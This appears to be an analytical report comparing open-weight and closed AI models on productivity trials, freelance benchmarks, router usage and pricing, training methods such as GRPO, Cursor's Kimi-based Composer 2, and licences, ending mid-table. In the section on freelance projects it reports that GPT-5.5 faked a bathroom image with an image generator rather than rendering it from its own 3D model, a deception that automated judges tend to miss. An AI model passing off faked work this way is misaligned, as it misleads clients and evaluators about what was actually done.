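Getting acceptable code from a model may still take a long time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude models.

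Experts who knew their projects well took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The best models of the time could already complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own, but such a score didn't mean that AI would save these experts time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, covering more than 800 tasks, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero.

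METR considers these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take a person twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their time. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger.

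TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The 25% figure may partly reflect luck, as the highest of 57 estimates usually does. The difference between 6% and 12% is a better sign that the speed-up varies between tasks.

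Neither trial compared open-weight models with closed ones. A trial could do this by letting everyone use AI and randomly assigning an open-weight or closed model to each task. It would measure the difference buyers care about, and it would avoid METR's recruitment problem because nobody would have to work without AI.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do jobs for which clients paid human freelancers. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth more than $140,000. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare what it delivers with the professional's version. A project counts as automated if the agent's work is at least as good.

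When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives mid-2026 results for three newer models, along with verdicts from an experimental automated judge the organisation built.

| Model | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, automated judge |
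|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | none given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages amount to 38, 20 and 15 projects. The difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, but Fable 5's lead is harder to attribute to chance. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more.

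The automated judge more than doubled the scores of the two models it graded in the table, though it mostly put models in the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it should have produced from its own 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, which current AI agents do poorly. An automated judge may therefore be good enough to rank models but too lenient to show how much paid work they can do.

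Freelance projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. The Center for AI Safety therefore rejects time horizons as a summary of freelance work. AI can finish some long coding jobs in minutes but still fails at quicker tasks such as transcribing music. A doubling of METR's time horizon doesn't imply any particular rise in the share of freelance projects that a model can complete.

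None of the eight systems in the mid-2026 comparison is an open-weight model, so the best-known test of paid freelance work does not yet provide an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. At $50 per project, running one on all 240 projects would cost at most $12,000, plus the human judges' time.

A high score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI could replace a freelancer. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI that scores better on this and two similar benchmarks to be more useful in practice, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Real jobs also include working out what the client wants and adapting when that changes.

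Some tests of office work do include open-weight models. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on the second version of GDPval-AA, the widest rating gap among the benchmarks it compared. On the usual rating scale, that means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, the private test of office tasks, Fable 5 led by only 31 points.

| Evidence | Measure of success | Open-weight models |
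|---|---|---|
| METR, code review | Maintainer would merge the change | None |
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | Time per task | None reported |
| METR, second trial | Time per task | No separate result |
| Center for AI Safety, Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as a professional's | None |
| GDPval-AA | Rating of office work | Kimi K3 and others |

The studies closest to real work give good reason to discount benchmark scores. But their evidence comes almost entirely from closed models, so they don't show whether to discount open-weight models' scores more.

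### Most of the tokens, a quarter of the money

Many developers use AI models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to dozens of labs and hosting companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Measure | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, week of 1 December 2025 | 31% | 69% |
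| Tokens, week of 23 November 2026 | 78% | 22% |
| Spending, late 2026 | Just over a quarter | Nearly three-quarters |

Which kind of model leads the platform therefore depends on whether you count tokens or spending. If the two sets of shares cover roughly the same traffic, closed models account for 22% of the tokens and about 74% of the spending, and open-weight models for 78% and 26%. The average closed token then costs about ten times as much as the average open-weight one, since (74/22) ÷ (26/78) ≈ 10.

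Token counts also give a lot of weight to agents, which resend a growing record of their work to the model at every step. In October the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, agents made 21% of requests but accounted for 79% of tokens and 54% of spending. OpenRouter infers which customers are agents from signs such as frequent tool use and short gaps between requests, so some of the customers it counts as agents have a person supervising them closely.

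Much of this repeated text is cached input. New input costs nearly eight times as much, and output 28 times as much. The 78% share therefore mainly shows where customers send long, repetitive agent jobs, and doesn't mean that people prefer an open-weight model for 78% of their tasks.

凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data, explains why the average price fell from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens during 2026. Caching accounted for 33% of the fall, the move to cheaper open-weight models for 28%, and the growing share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens, for 16%. Lower launch prices for new models contributed only about 3%, so customers saved money mostly by changing what they bought.

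The most used model isn't the highest-scoring one either. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November. An earlier version came second with 15.4 trillion. Kimi K3.1 Pro wasn't among the top four, although its weights had been out for more than two weeks and it scored at least 14 points higher than any other open-weight model on the October Intelligence Index.

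Price is the likely reason. Over the year, DeepSeek had 46% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter but only 31% of the spending on them, according to 凤凰网科技, so its tokens cost about half as much on average as those from other open-weight developers. Customers may gain nothing from the extra 14 points on a job that both models can do.

### What usage figures leave out

OpenRouter's customers are a small and unusual part of the market. Yicai Global reports that OpenRouter's figures exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private servers, consumer apps and websites. So they don't count people who use ChatGPT directly, or a bank that runs DeepSeek's weights in its own data centre.

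By a rough calculation, OpenRouter captures only a small part of spending on AI models. It handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. At $0.14 per million, these would have cost at most $35 million, or about $1.8 billion a year. In August, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Spending on all developers' models through OpenRouter is therefore less than 3% of one closed developer's revenue.

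A great deal of open-weight use also happens outside OpenRouter. Fireworks, a company that hosts models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. OpenRouter averaged about 36 trillion a day in that record week in November. The two figures shouldn't be added, because a router can pass its requests to hosting companies and the same tokens could appear in both.

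The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar router. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the router's tokens in August. This makes it less likely that the change on OpenRouter came from a few large customers. But both services attract developers who want to switch easily between models, so even together their figures don't establish open-weight models' share of the whole market.

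Surveys can reach people who don't use routers. In one that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. These groups add up to 100%, so the percentages cover only developers who already use AI models. Surveys like this also give the same weight to someone who tries a small model at the weekend as to a company that sends billions of tokens a day. In the Mozilla survey, open models were used in finished products or services 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

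Hugging Face publishes download counts, which include downloads by some people who run models privately. The counts are a poor measure of use, because one downloaded copy can serve a million customers or never be used, and automated software can download the same files every day. They are also skewed towards small models, because far more people have a computer that can run one.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
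|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter and Vercel | Tokens sent through the router, plus spending on OpenRouter | Direct customers, consumer apps, private servers |
| Mozilla's survey | Developers who report using each kind of model | How much they use it or spend |
| Hugging Face downloads | Copies of the files | Whether anyone runs them, and use through hosting companies |

### The puzzle of 2025

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, the economists Nagle and Yue (2025) studied why so few people used open-weight models, a year before those models took most of OpenRouter's tokens. They combined OpenRouter's data for May to September 2025 with scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena. Open models had 21% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue. These models averaged $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models, and scored about 90% as high on the science test GPQA.

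Customers used GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B, so some were apparently paying more for a worse model. Qwen scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1, and also did better on the coding test LiveCodeBench. It cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 cost $2.00.

To check whether this was a general pattern, Nagle and Yue fitted a regression to the models' usage in July 2025:

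log(tokens) = *a* · log(price) + *b* · (benchmark scores) + *c* · (open or closed) + error

The coefficient *c* measures how much less people used an open model than a closed one with the same price and scores. It ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1, depending on which benchmarks the equation included. Because tokens are on a log scale, −1.0 means the open model got e^(−1.0) = 0.37 times as much use, or 63% less, and −2.1 means 88% less. The result was not statistically significant in versions of the equation that let the effect of openness vary with the scores, and Nagle and Yue emphasise that the results do not prove that openness *causes* low use.

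They also simulated everyone using a closed model switching to an open one that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark, where one existed. In the simulation, average prices fell by about 70%. Extending this result to the whole market gave their preferred estimate of $24.8 billion in possible savings in 2025.

That figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from the behaviour of less than about 1% of the market, and the other estimates of market size raise the possible savings to as high as $48 billion. Nagle and Yue also acknowledge that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model, so part of the supposed underuse of open models was the continued use of older closed models.

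In the simulation, a model is "better" if it scores higher on one of four tests: three public benchmarks and LMArena's ratings. None of these measures how well a model works as an agent. The price comparison uses the cost per input token, but a cheap model can lose its advantage if it needs many more tokens for a job. CAISI compares the cost per solved task, which is closer to what a customer pays.

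Nagle and Yue list about ten possible explanations, including poor benchmarks, switching costs and ignorance of newer models, but their data can't distinguish between them. In a later summary, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025), Nagle compares buyers' caution to the old saying that nobody was ever fired for buying Microsoft. He advises the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, so he has some interest in presenting open models as undervalued.

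Later spending suggests that the benchmarks were a large part of the problem. Open-weight models' share of spending on OpenRouter rose from 4% in mid-2025 to about a quarter in late 2026. OpenRouter attributes the growth partly to open-weight models becoming good enough for agent work during the year. Brand loyalty and caution presumably persisted. If improved agent performance attracted the new customers, then many who avoided open models in 2025 had probably noticed a weakness that GPQA doesn't measure.

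In March 2026, Interconnects AI's *What comes next with open models* similarly described many of closed models' best improvements over open ones as "totally unmeasured on public benchmarks". But the growth of agents also made price more important, because agents use many tokens. OpenRouter's totals don't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from customers' larger bills.

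### Why people choose a model with a lower score

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis tested models on four benchmarks of coding, web research and other agent work, and Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5. The firm's staff still prefer Fable for their daily work. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model, such as the coding agent Claude Code, and because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

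The comparison was not blind, and the staff may prefer Claude because they are used to it. But the firm noticed a similar mismatch between scores and user experience with two closed models. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tests, but Opus gave users a better experience because OpenAI's coding software was still crude by comparison. So people can prefer a lower-scoring model without being prejudiced against open weights.

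The software around a model can be changed, at least in part. Moonshot ran most of its own tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro inside Claude Code. A company that does the same could find out how much of Fable's appeal comes from the model rather than the product, although Anthropic presumably designed Claude Code to work best with its own models.

An average score can also hide differences in how reliably models handle long inputs. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several passages hidden in a million tokens of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89%, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. An agent that overlooks one instruction in its own long record can waste hours of work, even if it handles each short step well.

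Many companies also find open-weight models harder to run. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers cited computing costs as a problem, 24% maintenance and 23% the complexity of deployment, while 17% said that performance wasn't good enough. Developers who had given up on open models mentioned operational problems more often than those who still used them, but they didn't mention cost more often. Mozilla concludes that the obstacle is tooling, not capability. This may overstate the contrast, since 17% isn't far below the other figures and Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but problems with tooling are a plausible reason why open models reach production less often.

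Some buyers care more about where their data goes than about any benchmark. A hospital that runs the weights on its own machines can keep patient records inside the building. It then has to arrange security and legal compliance itself, whereas closed developers usually offer certified services and a promise not to store data. In the survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a problem with open models. The share ranged from 18% in Greater China to 39% in South Asia.

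Some of these worries come from confusing the company that trained a model with the company that runs it. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents could intercept their queries to a foreign model even if the organisations ran it locally. Queries go to whoever operates the machines, so a Chinese model on an American company's own servers doesn't need to send anything to China. Buyers can still reasonably worry about how a model behaves or who is liable for its mistakes.

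Switching models also takes work. A team may have spent months adjusting its prompts and checks to the quirks of one model, and a replacement that is slightly better on average may fail in new ways. OpenRouter removes the easiest part of this work by giving customers one interface to every model. That is probably one reason its token shares changed so quickly, and it's a reason to expect slower changes among companies with direct contracts. Lambert says licence terms haven't determined which models people adopt so far, and he thinks many users ignore them.

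### Western and Chinese models of equal quality

Lambert says that Western open-weight models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones with the same performance and size, even though the Chinese models usually come out earlier. If he's right, buyers care about something other than scores and hardware costs, and trust in the developer is an obvious candidate. He doesn't say how large the difference is or how he measures adoption.

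This is compatible with OpenRouter's figures, in which 凤凰网科技 found that seven Chinese developers had 83% of all open-weight tokens over the year. Lambert compares models of equal quality, and until October there were few Western models to compare. He counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than any Western one before Meta released Muse Spark Open and the American start-up Reflection announced its first model. Chinese developers can therefore have most of the total use even if buyers would choose a Western model whenever two were equally good.

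Muse Spark Open allows an early check on whether customers prefer Western models, because Lambert rates its performance close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. Five weeks after its release, it was outside OpenRouter's top four, so it processed no more than 10.2 trillion tokens in a week when the two versions of V4.1 Flash processed 80 trillion, more than seven times as many. The comparison isn't quite fair to Lambert, since the models may differ in size and price, and the companies most concerned about a model's origin may not buy through a router. But it suggests that any preference for Western models is weak among customers who mainly want cheap tokens.

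### Usage as evidence of value

Which of two models is the sensible choice can depend on how much a failure costs the customer. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time, while an expensive one costs $5 and succeeds 85% of the time. If a failure wastes $50 of an employee's time, the cheap model averages $0.50 + 0.30 × $50 = $15.50 per task and the expensive one averages $5 + 0.15 × $50 = $12.50. If an automatic check catches failures and each failure costs only $2, the cheap model averages $1.10 and the expensive one $5.30.

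The first customer should buy the expensive model and the second the cheap one, even though they agree about which is more capable. If the second customer runs a thousand times as many tasks, the cheap model will account for nearly all the tokens. Usage is therefore evidence of a model's value to particular users at a particular price, but it isn't a capability score. OpenRouter's split between tokens and spending is what we would expect if many customers behave like these two.

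Usage can shift even between equally accurate models. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and ran each task three times. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 shared the top ranking for accuracy, with Fable 5.1 succeeding in 58 of 63 runs. Fable 5.1 was cheaper, at $75 for all the runs, or about $1.29 per success. A developer who switched from Opus 5 to the newer Fable 5.1 because of this test would change the usage figures without believing that Fable 5.1 solved more tasks.

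Usage figures are more informative when a price changes. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August, the first such increase by an open-weight developer. Three months later, DeepSeek's models still held the top two places on OpenRouter. Many customers were evidently willing to pay more than the old price, although DeepSeek had released newer versions by then and output is only a small part of what agents use.

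## What an open-weight release gives other developers

Most customers on OpenRouter rent open-weight models as finished products. Other AI developers can repeat the training methods that a model's developer describes, train the weights further, or use the model's answers as training data. A release can also help the model's own developer, because hosting companies will run the model on computers that the developer doesn't have.

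### The method behind DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. Four months earlier, OpenAI's o1-preview had shown that a model could get much better at maths and coding by reasoning at length before it answered, but OpenAI kept its training method secret. The paper DeepSeek released with R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described a training method in enough detail for others to try it.

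The central technique is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had first published in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward *r*, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

A = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy.

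This training alone raised the single-attempt score of DeepSeek's base model on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added several thousand worked examples at the start and more training at the end. The paper also described two approaches that failed, which probably saved other teams some time.

DeepSeek withheld its training data and code, which made its results hard to reproduce. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and scored only 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same starting model. The researchers reached 50% in March 2025 after developing several changes of their own, then published their code and data.

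Smaller experiments were quicker and cost little. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used methods similar to R1's to train a small model to solve number puzzles for less than $30. In February another Berkeley project, DeepScaleR, took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had released alongside R1 and raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.8% to 43.1% for about $4,500.

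Neither project reproduced R1. Pan's model could solve only one kind of puzzle, and DeepScaleR started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's own training at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the base model, and neither figure includes earlier experiments. The AIME results are also less reliable because ByteDance's and DeepScaleR's starting models both came from the Qwen2.5 family, and one model in that family could reproduce a fifth of the AIME 2024 questions from memory.

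### Answers as training data

R1's licence lets other developers train their models on its answers, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek did this itself, training six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 samples. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after this training, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same model.

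For a developer with a small model, copying R1's reasoning therefore worked much better than repeating R1's training, and it took less skill. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had withheld, and by February it had published 220,000 maths problems with solutions written by R1. Anyone could train on those without running R1.

### A coding model built on Kimi

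The best-documented product built on open weights in 2026 is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor's launch post on 19 March called the model "frontier-level" but didn't name the model it was built on. A developer then found an identifier for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's API. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that one of Cursor's founders acknowledged the omission.

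Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then described the process in detail. Cursor continued training Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on software tasks in close copies of the environment its customers work in.

| Benchmark | Composer 1.5 | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 44.2 | 36.0 | none given | 61.3 |
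| Terminal-Bench | 47.9 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.9 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

How much Cursor's training improved Kimi K2.5 depends on which score for the original model is right. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is 8.6 points over the score Cursor measured, but only 0.7 points over the score Moonshot published. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is at least 10.9 points whichever score is used.

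The largest gain, 25.3 points, is on a private test that Cursor drew from its own engineers' work. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor used this test throughout training. The gain is good evidence that Composer 2 suits Cursor's product, but weaker evidence that it is better at coding in general.

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing several base models on coding knowledge, how well they predicted the text of Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they ran. Before the extra training, Kimi K2.5 scored lower than Cursor's existing model, Composer 1.5, on all three benchmarks in Cursor's tests. The weights therefore gave Cursor a model that responded well to more training, rather than an immediately better product.

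Cursor also used DeepSeek's published methods in Composer 2. It made two corrections to DeepSeek's GRPO, one of which was to stop dividing each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two answers are both correct, but one gets a reward of 1.02 for slightly neater code and the other gets 1.00, the mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01. DeepSeek's formula then gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same values it gives to a right answer and a wrong one. Cursor's version gives them +0.01 and −0.01.

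### How much of the work the weights save

A Cursor vice president said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into Moonshot's Kimi base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to Particle.news. By that estimate, without Kimi, Cursor would have needed about a third more computing than it used, along with the data and experience to train a base model.

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, built on the same Kimi weights. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the computing at 85%, with the base model accounting for the rest. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

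By DeepSeek's figures, the training that turned its base model into R1 in early 2025 took about 5% as much computing as training the base model. A developer that started from the same base and repeated that training would have got about 95% of the total computing for free, compared with 15% for Composer 2.5. The two companies count computing differently, but the figures suggest that free weights save a smaller share of the work for developers that train heavily. A company that adapts a model only lightly still saves nearly all of it.

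### The floor effect

Once a model's weights are public, any developer able to run and adapt them can start from that model's capabilities. The best open-weight model therefore sets a minimum capability for the products of every developer willing to use it.

Suppose a follower's own best model is twelve months behind the frontier and the best open-weight model is four months behind. By adopting the open-weight model, the follower cuts its lag by eight months without training anything. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a twelve-month lag means the leading model can handle tasks about ten times as long as the follower's model can. With a four-month lag, the leading model can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long.

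The frontier keeps moving while the follower adapts the model. If that takes three months, the follower's product comes out seven months behind, or less if the extra training improves the model. That is still at least five months closer to the frontier than its own models would have been, assuming they stayed twelve months behind.

An open-weight release changes where the followers stand relative to each other more than it changes their competition with the leader. If the released model is four months behind the leader, developers that were twelve, eight and six months behind can all move up to four months, so they lose their advantages over each other. A developer that was three months behind gains nothing from the weights, and neither does the leader.

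Adopting someone else's weights also doesn't give a follower the ability to build a model of that quality. If open-weight developers stopped publishing, the follower could still use the last model it copied, but that model would fall a month further behind every month. To keep up, the follower would have to rely on its own training, which in this example started twelve months behind.

### What the weights leave out

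Downloaded weights come without the training data, so developers that adapt a model need data of their own. Cursor had records of how programmers use coding agents, and it built its training tasks to match the most common requests. A company without such records might be unable to make Composer 2 from the same Kimi weights.

The weights also don't include the systems that developers use for training. Cursor's reinforcement learning ran on chips in three regions, with coding environments in a fourth as well. Each of its computing clusters could manage hundreds of thousands of these environments and start more than 500 a second. Cursor also ran a shadow copy of its own product so that the model could practise with the real tools.

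Running such systems takes experienced staff. Cursor found that a faster but less exact method of division made training fail after about a hundred steps in one number format but did no harm in another. A team without specialists could lose weeks to a fault like that. But developers share some of this knowledge. Cursor published some of its low-level code, and ByteDance had earlier published its GRPO improvements.

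Downloading a model doesn't provide the computing power to use it, and adapting a model can take far more computing power than running it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the 816-billion-parameter model on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) covers free software for training it further. But training every parameter by the usual method takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 13 terabytes in total. That would fill 93 of Nvidia's H200 chips, not counting the memory for the training text. Methods that change only a small part of the model need far less memory.

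### Computing power from outside hosts

Moonshot had too little computing power for its own customers in July 2026. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, so Moonshot couldn't easily buy enough chips to fix the shortage.

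Releasing Kimi K3's weights let other companies serve the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that this would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others had already built. On 27 July, the date by which Moonshot had promised the weights, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter (Willison, 2026). The number of providers doesn't measure how much capacity they added, but they could serve some of the customers Moonshot would otherwise have had to turn away.

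Hosting companies also rent out computing for training. Cursor got access to Kimi K2.5 through one of them, Fireworks, which ran the model during reinforcement learning while Cursor's own systems updated the weights. Moonshot called this an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). A developer that can pay to rent machines can therefore build on an open-weight model without owning all the hardware.

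### Licence terms

R1's licence put almost no conditions on other developers. The larger releases of 2026 have more restrictive licences, which mainly limit companies that sell access to the model. Under the Kimi K3 licence, such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue in any 12 months. The condition covers any commercial use of the model and of models derived from it.

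Earlier Kimi licences had only required large companies to display the model's name, according to Interconnected's *Kimi’s tightrope*. The new condition lets Moonshot earn money when other companies host the model, which may be why most of the seven providers charged the same price as Moonshot. Interconnected points out that contracts with American companies also expose Moonshot to American law.

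Muse Spark Open has a similar revenue threshold, but published accounts of it conflict. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that hosting companies need a separate agreement with Meta once their gross revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million *per month* across the entire business. A host earning $5 million a month would need an agreement under Riley's version but not under Lambert's. Riley's version is somewhat more plausible because it is closer to the Kimi K3 licence.

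The revenue threshold wouldn't stop most developers from building on the model. Riley reports that Meta charges developers no fee to adapt it or include it in their own software. They have to label their products as built with Muse Spark Open, and they can't use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

The terms on outputs could matter more to other developers. According to Lambert, all the conditions also apply to the model's answers and to models derived from it, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train a model on those answers. A small company that did so might have to pass on Meta's label and restrictions to its customers, though no court has tested this.

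Other American licences are looser. NVIDIA (2026) lets developers distribute modified versions of its open models and claims no ownership of their outputs. Meta itself released the much smaller Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence in August. Hugging Face (2026) describes Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, so developers can get some of the larger model's abilities under a looser licence.

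### Meta's release and the American–Chinese gap

Before October 2026, American open-weight models were far behind Chinese ones. In Meta's benchmark table, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agents, compared with 31.1 for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, both earlier American models. Muse Spark Open also beat every rival in the table, including the Chinese models, on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can choose the right software tools for a task.

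Chinese models stayed ahead in coding. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Meta reported scores of 76.4 for its own model and 85 for Kimi K3. Moonshot's lead may have been larger, since Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 on the same test. Lambert estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had roughly halved, but this is a judgement across many such results, and he doesn't give a calculation.

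The narrower gap lasted less than three weeks, until Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. That model was at least 14 points ahead of Muse Spark Open on the October Intelligence Index. In December, Amazon's Ergo reduced the gap again, to about three months on Raschka's measure.

Meta's release also changed the gap without making any American developer more capable. Muse Spark Open, which Meta let other people download in October, is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in August, so it already had a model of about the same quality.

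### Did a release narrow the gap?

The gap to the frontier may narrow after an open-weight release for reasons other than the release. Moonshot published Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained with similar methods to DeepSeek-R1, on the same day as R1, so at least one follower had developed a reasoning model without R1's help. Others might have done so a few months later, since they already knew from o1-preview that the approach could work.

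A published method can also help everyone without changing the gap, because the leading labs can read it too. In *How far behind are open models?*, the lag was shortest around R1's release and grew afterwards, even though every open-weight developer could by then use R1's weights and methods. The lag might have grown even more without R1, but we can't tell from the trend alone.

A better test would compare developers that used a release with similar ones that didn't. Suppose both groups were twelve months behind the frontier before the release. A year later, the developers that used it are six months behind and the others are nine. The test would attribute three months of the first group's six-month improvement to the release, since the second group improved by three months without it. This only works if the two groups had been catching up at the same rate beforehand.

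Even then, the developers that choose to build on open weights may be the ones with better staff or more money. Licences that bar companies above a revenue threshold from using a model could help with this problem, because researchers could compare companies just above the threshold with companies just below it. In practice, there may be too few companies near the threshold, and those above it can sign an agreement to use the model. Companies that don't use the weights may also learn from the published methods, which would make the release look less useful than it was.

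A single developer could run a cleaner experiment by putting two base models through the same further training. Cursor ran a partial version of this experiment with a small Qwen model. It gave three copies different amounts of extra training on code, then put all three through identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards. This supports the idea that a better starting point leads to a better product, but it doesn't measure what Kimi K2.5 contributed.

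To measure how much Kimi K2.5's weights contributed to Composer 2, Cursor would have to repeat the training from the best base model it could have used if Moonshot had kept Kimi K2.5 closed. If that version scored 55 on CursorBench, Kimi's weights would account for about 6 of the 17 points that separate Composer 2 from Composer 1.5, and Cursor's own work for the other 11. If it scored 61, Cursor could have done about as well without Moonshot's release.

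## What keeps the leading labs ahead

Open-weight models have caught up with a closed lab's breakthrough several times, and each time the closed labs soon moved ahead again. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis described this as a cycle that has run through three periods: early scaling, reasoning and agents. A closed lab opens each period with new research and a much stronger model, and other developers then work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap.

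### Three periods of catching up

Cloutier and colleagues used different benchmarks for each period, including short tests such as GSM8K and HumanEval for early scaling, and four tests of longer work, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, for agents. They ran most of the tests themselves. They set the period's best score on each benchmark to 100, scaled the other scores to match and averaged each model's results. The catch-up time is the time between the release of an early closed model in the period and the release of an open model that reached its average.

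| Period | Closed model | Open model that caught up | Catch-up time | Average time between frontier releases | Catch-up time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
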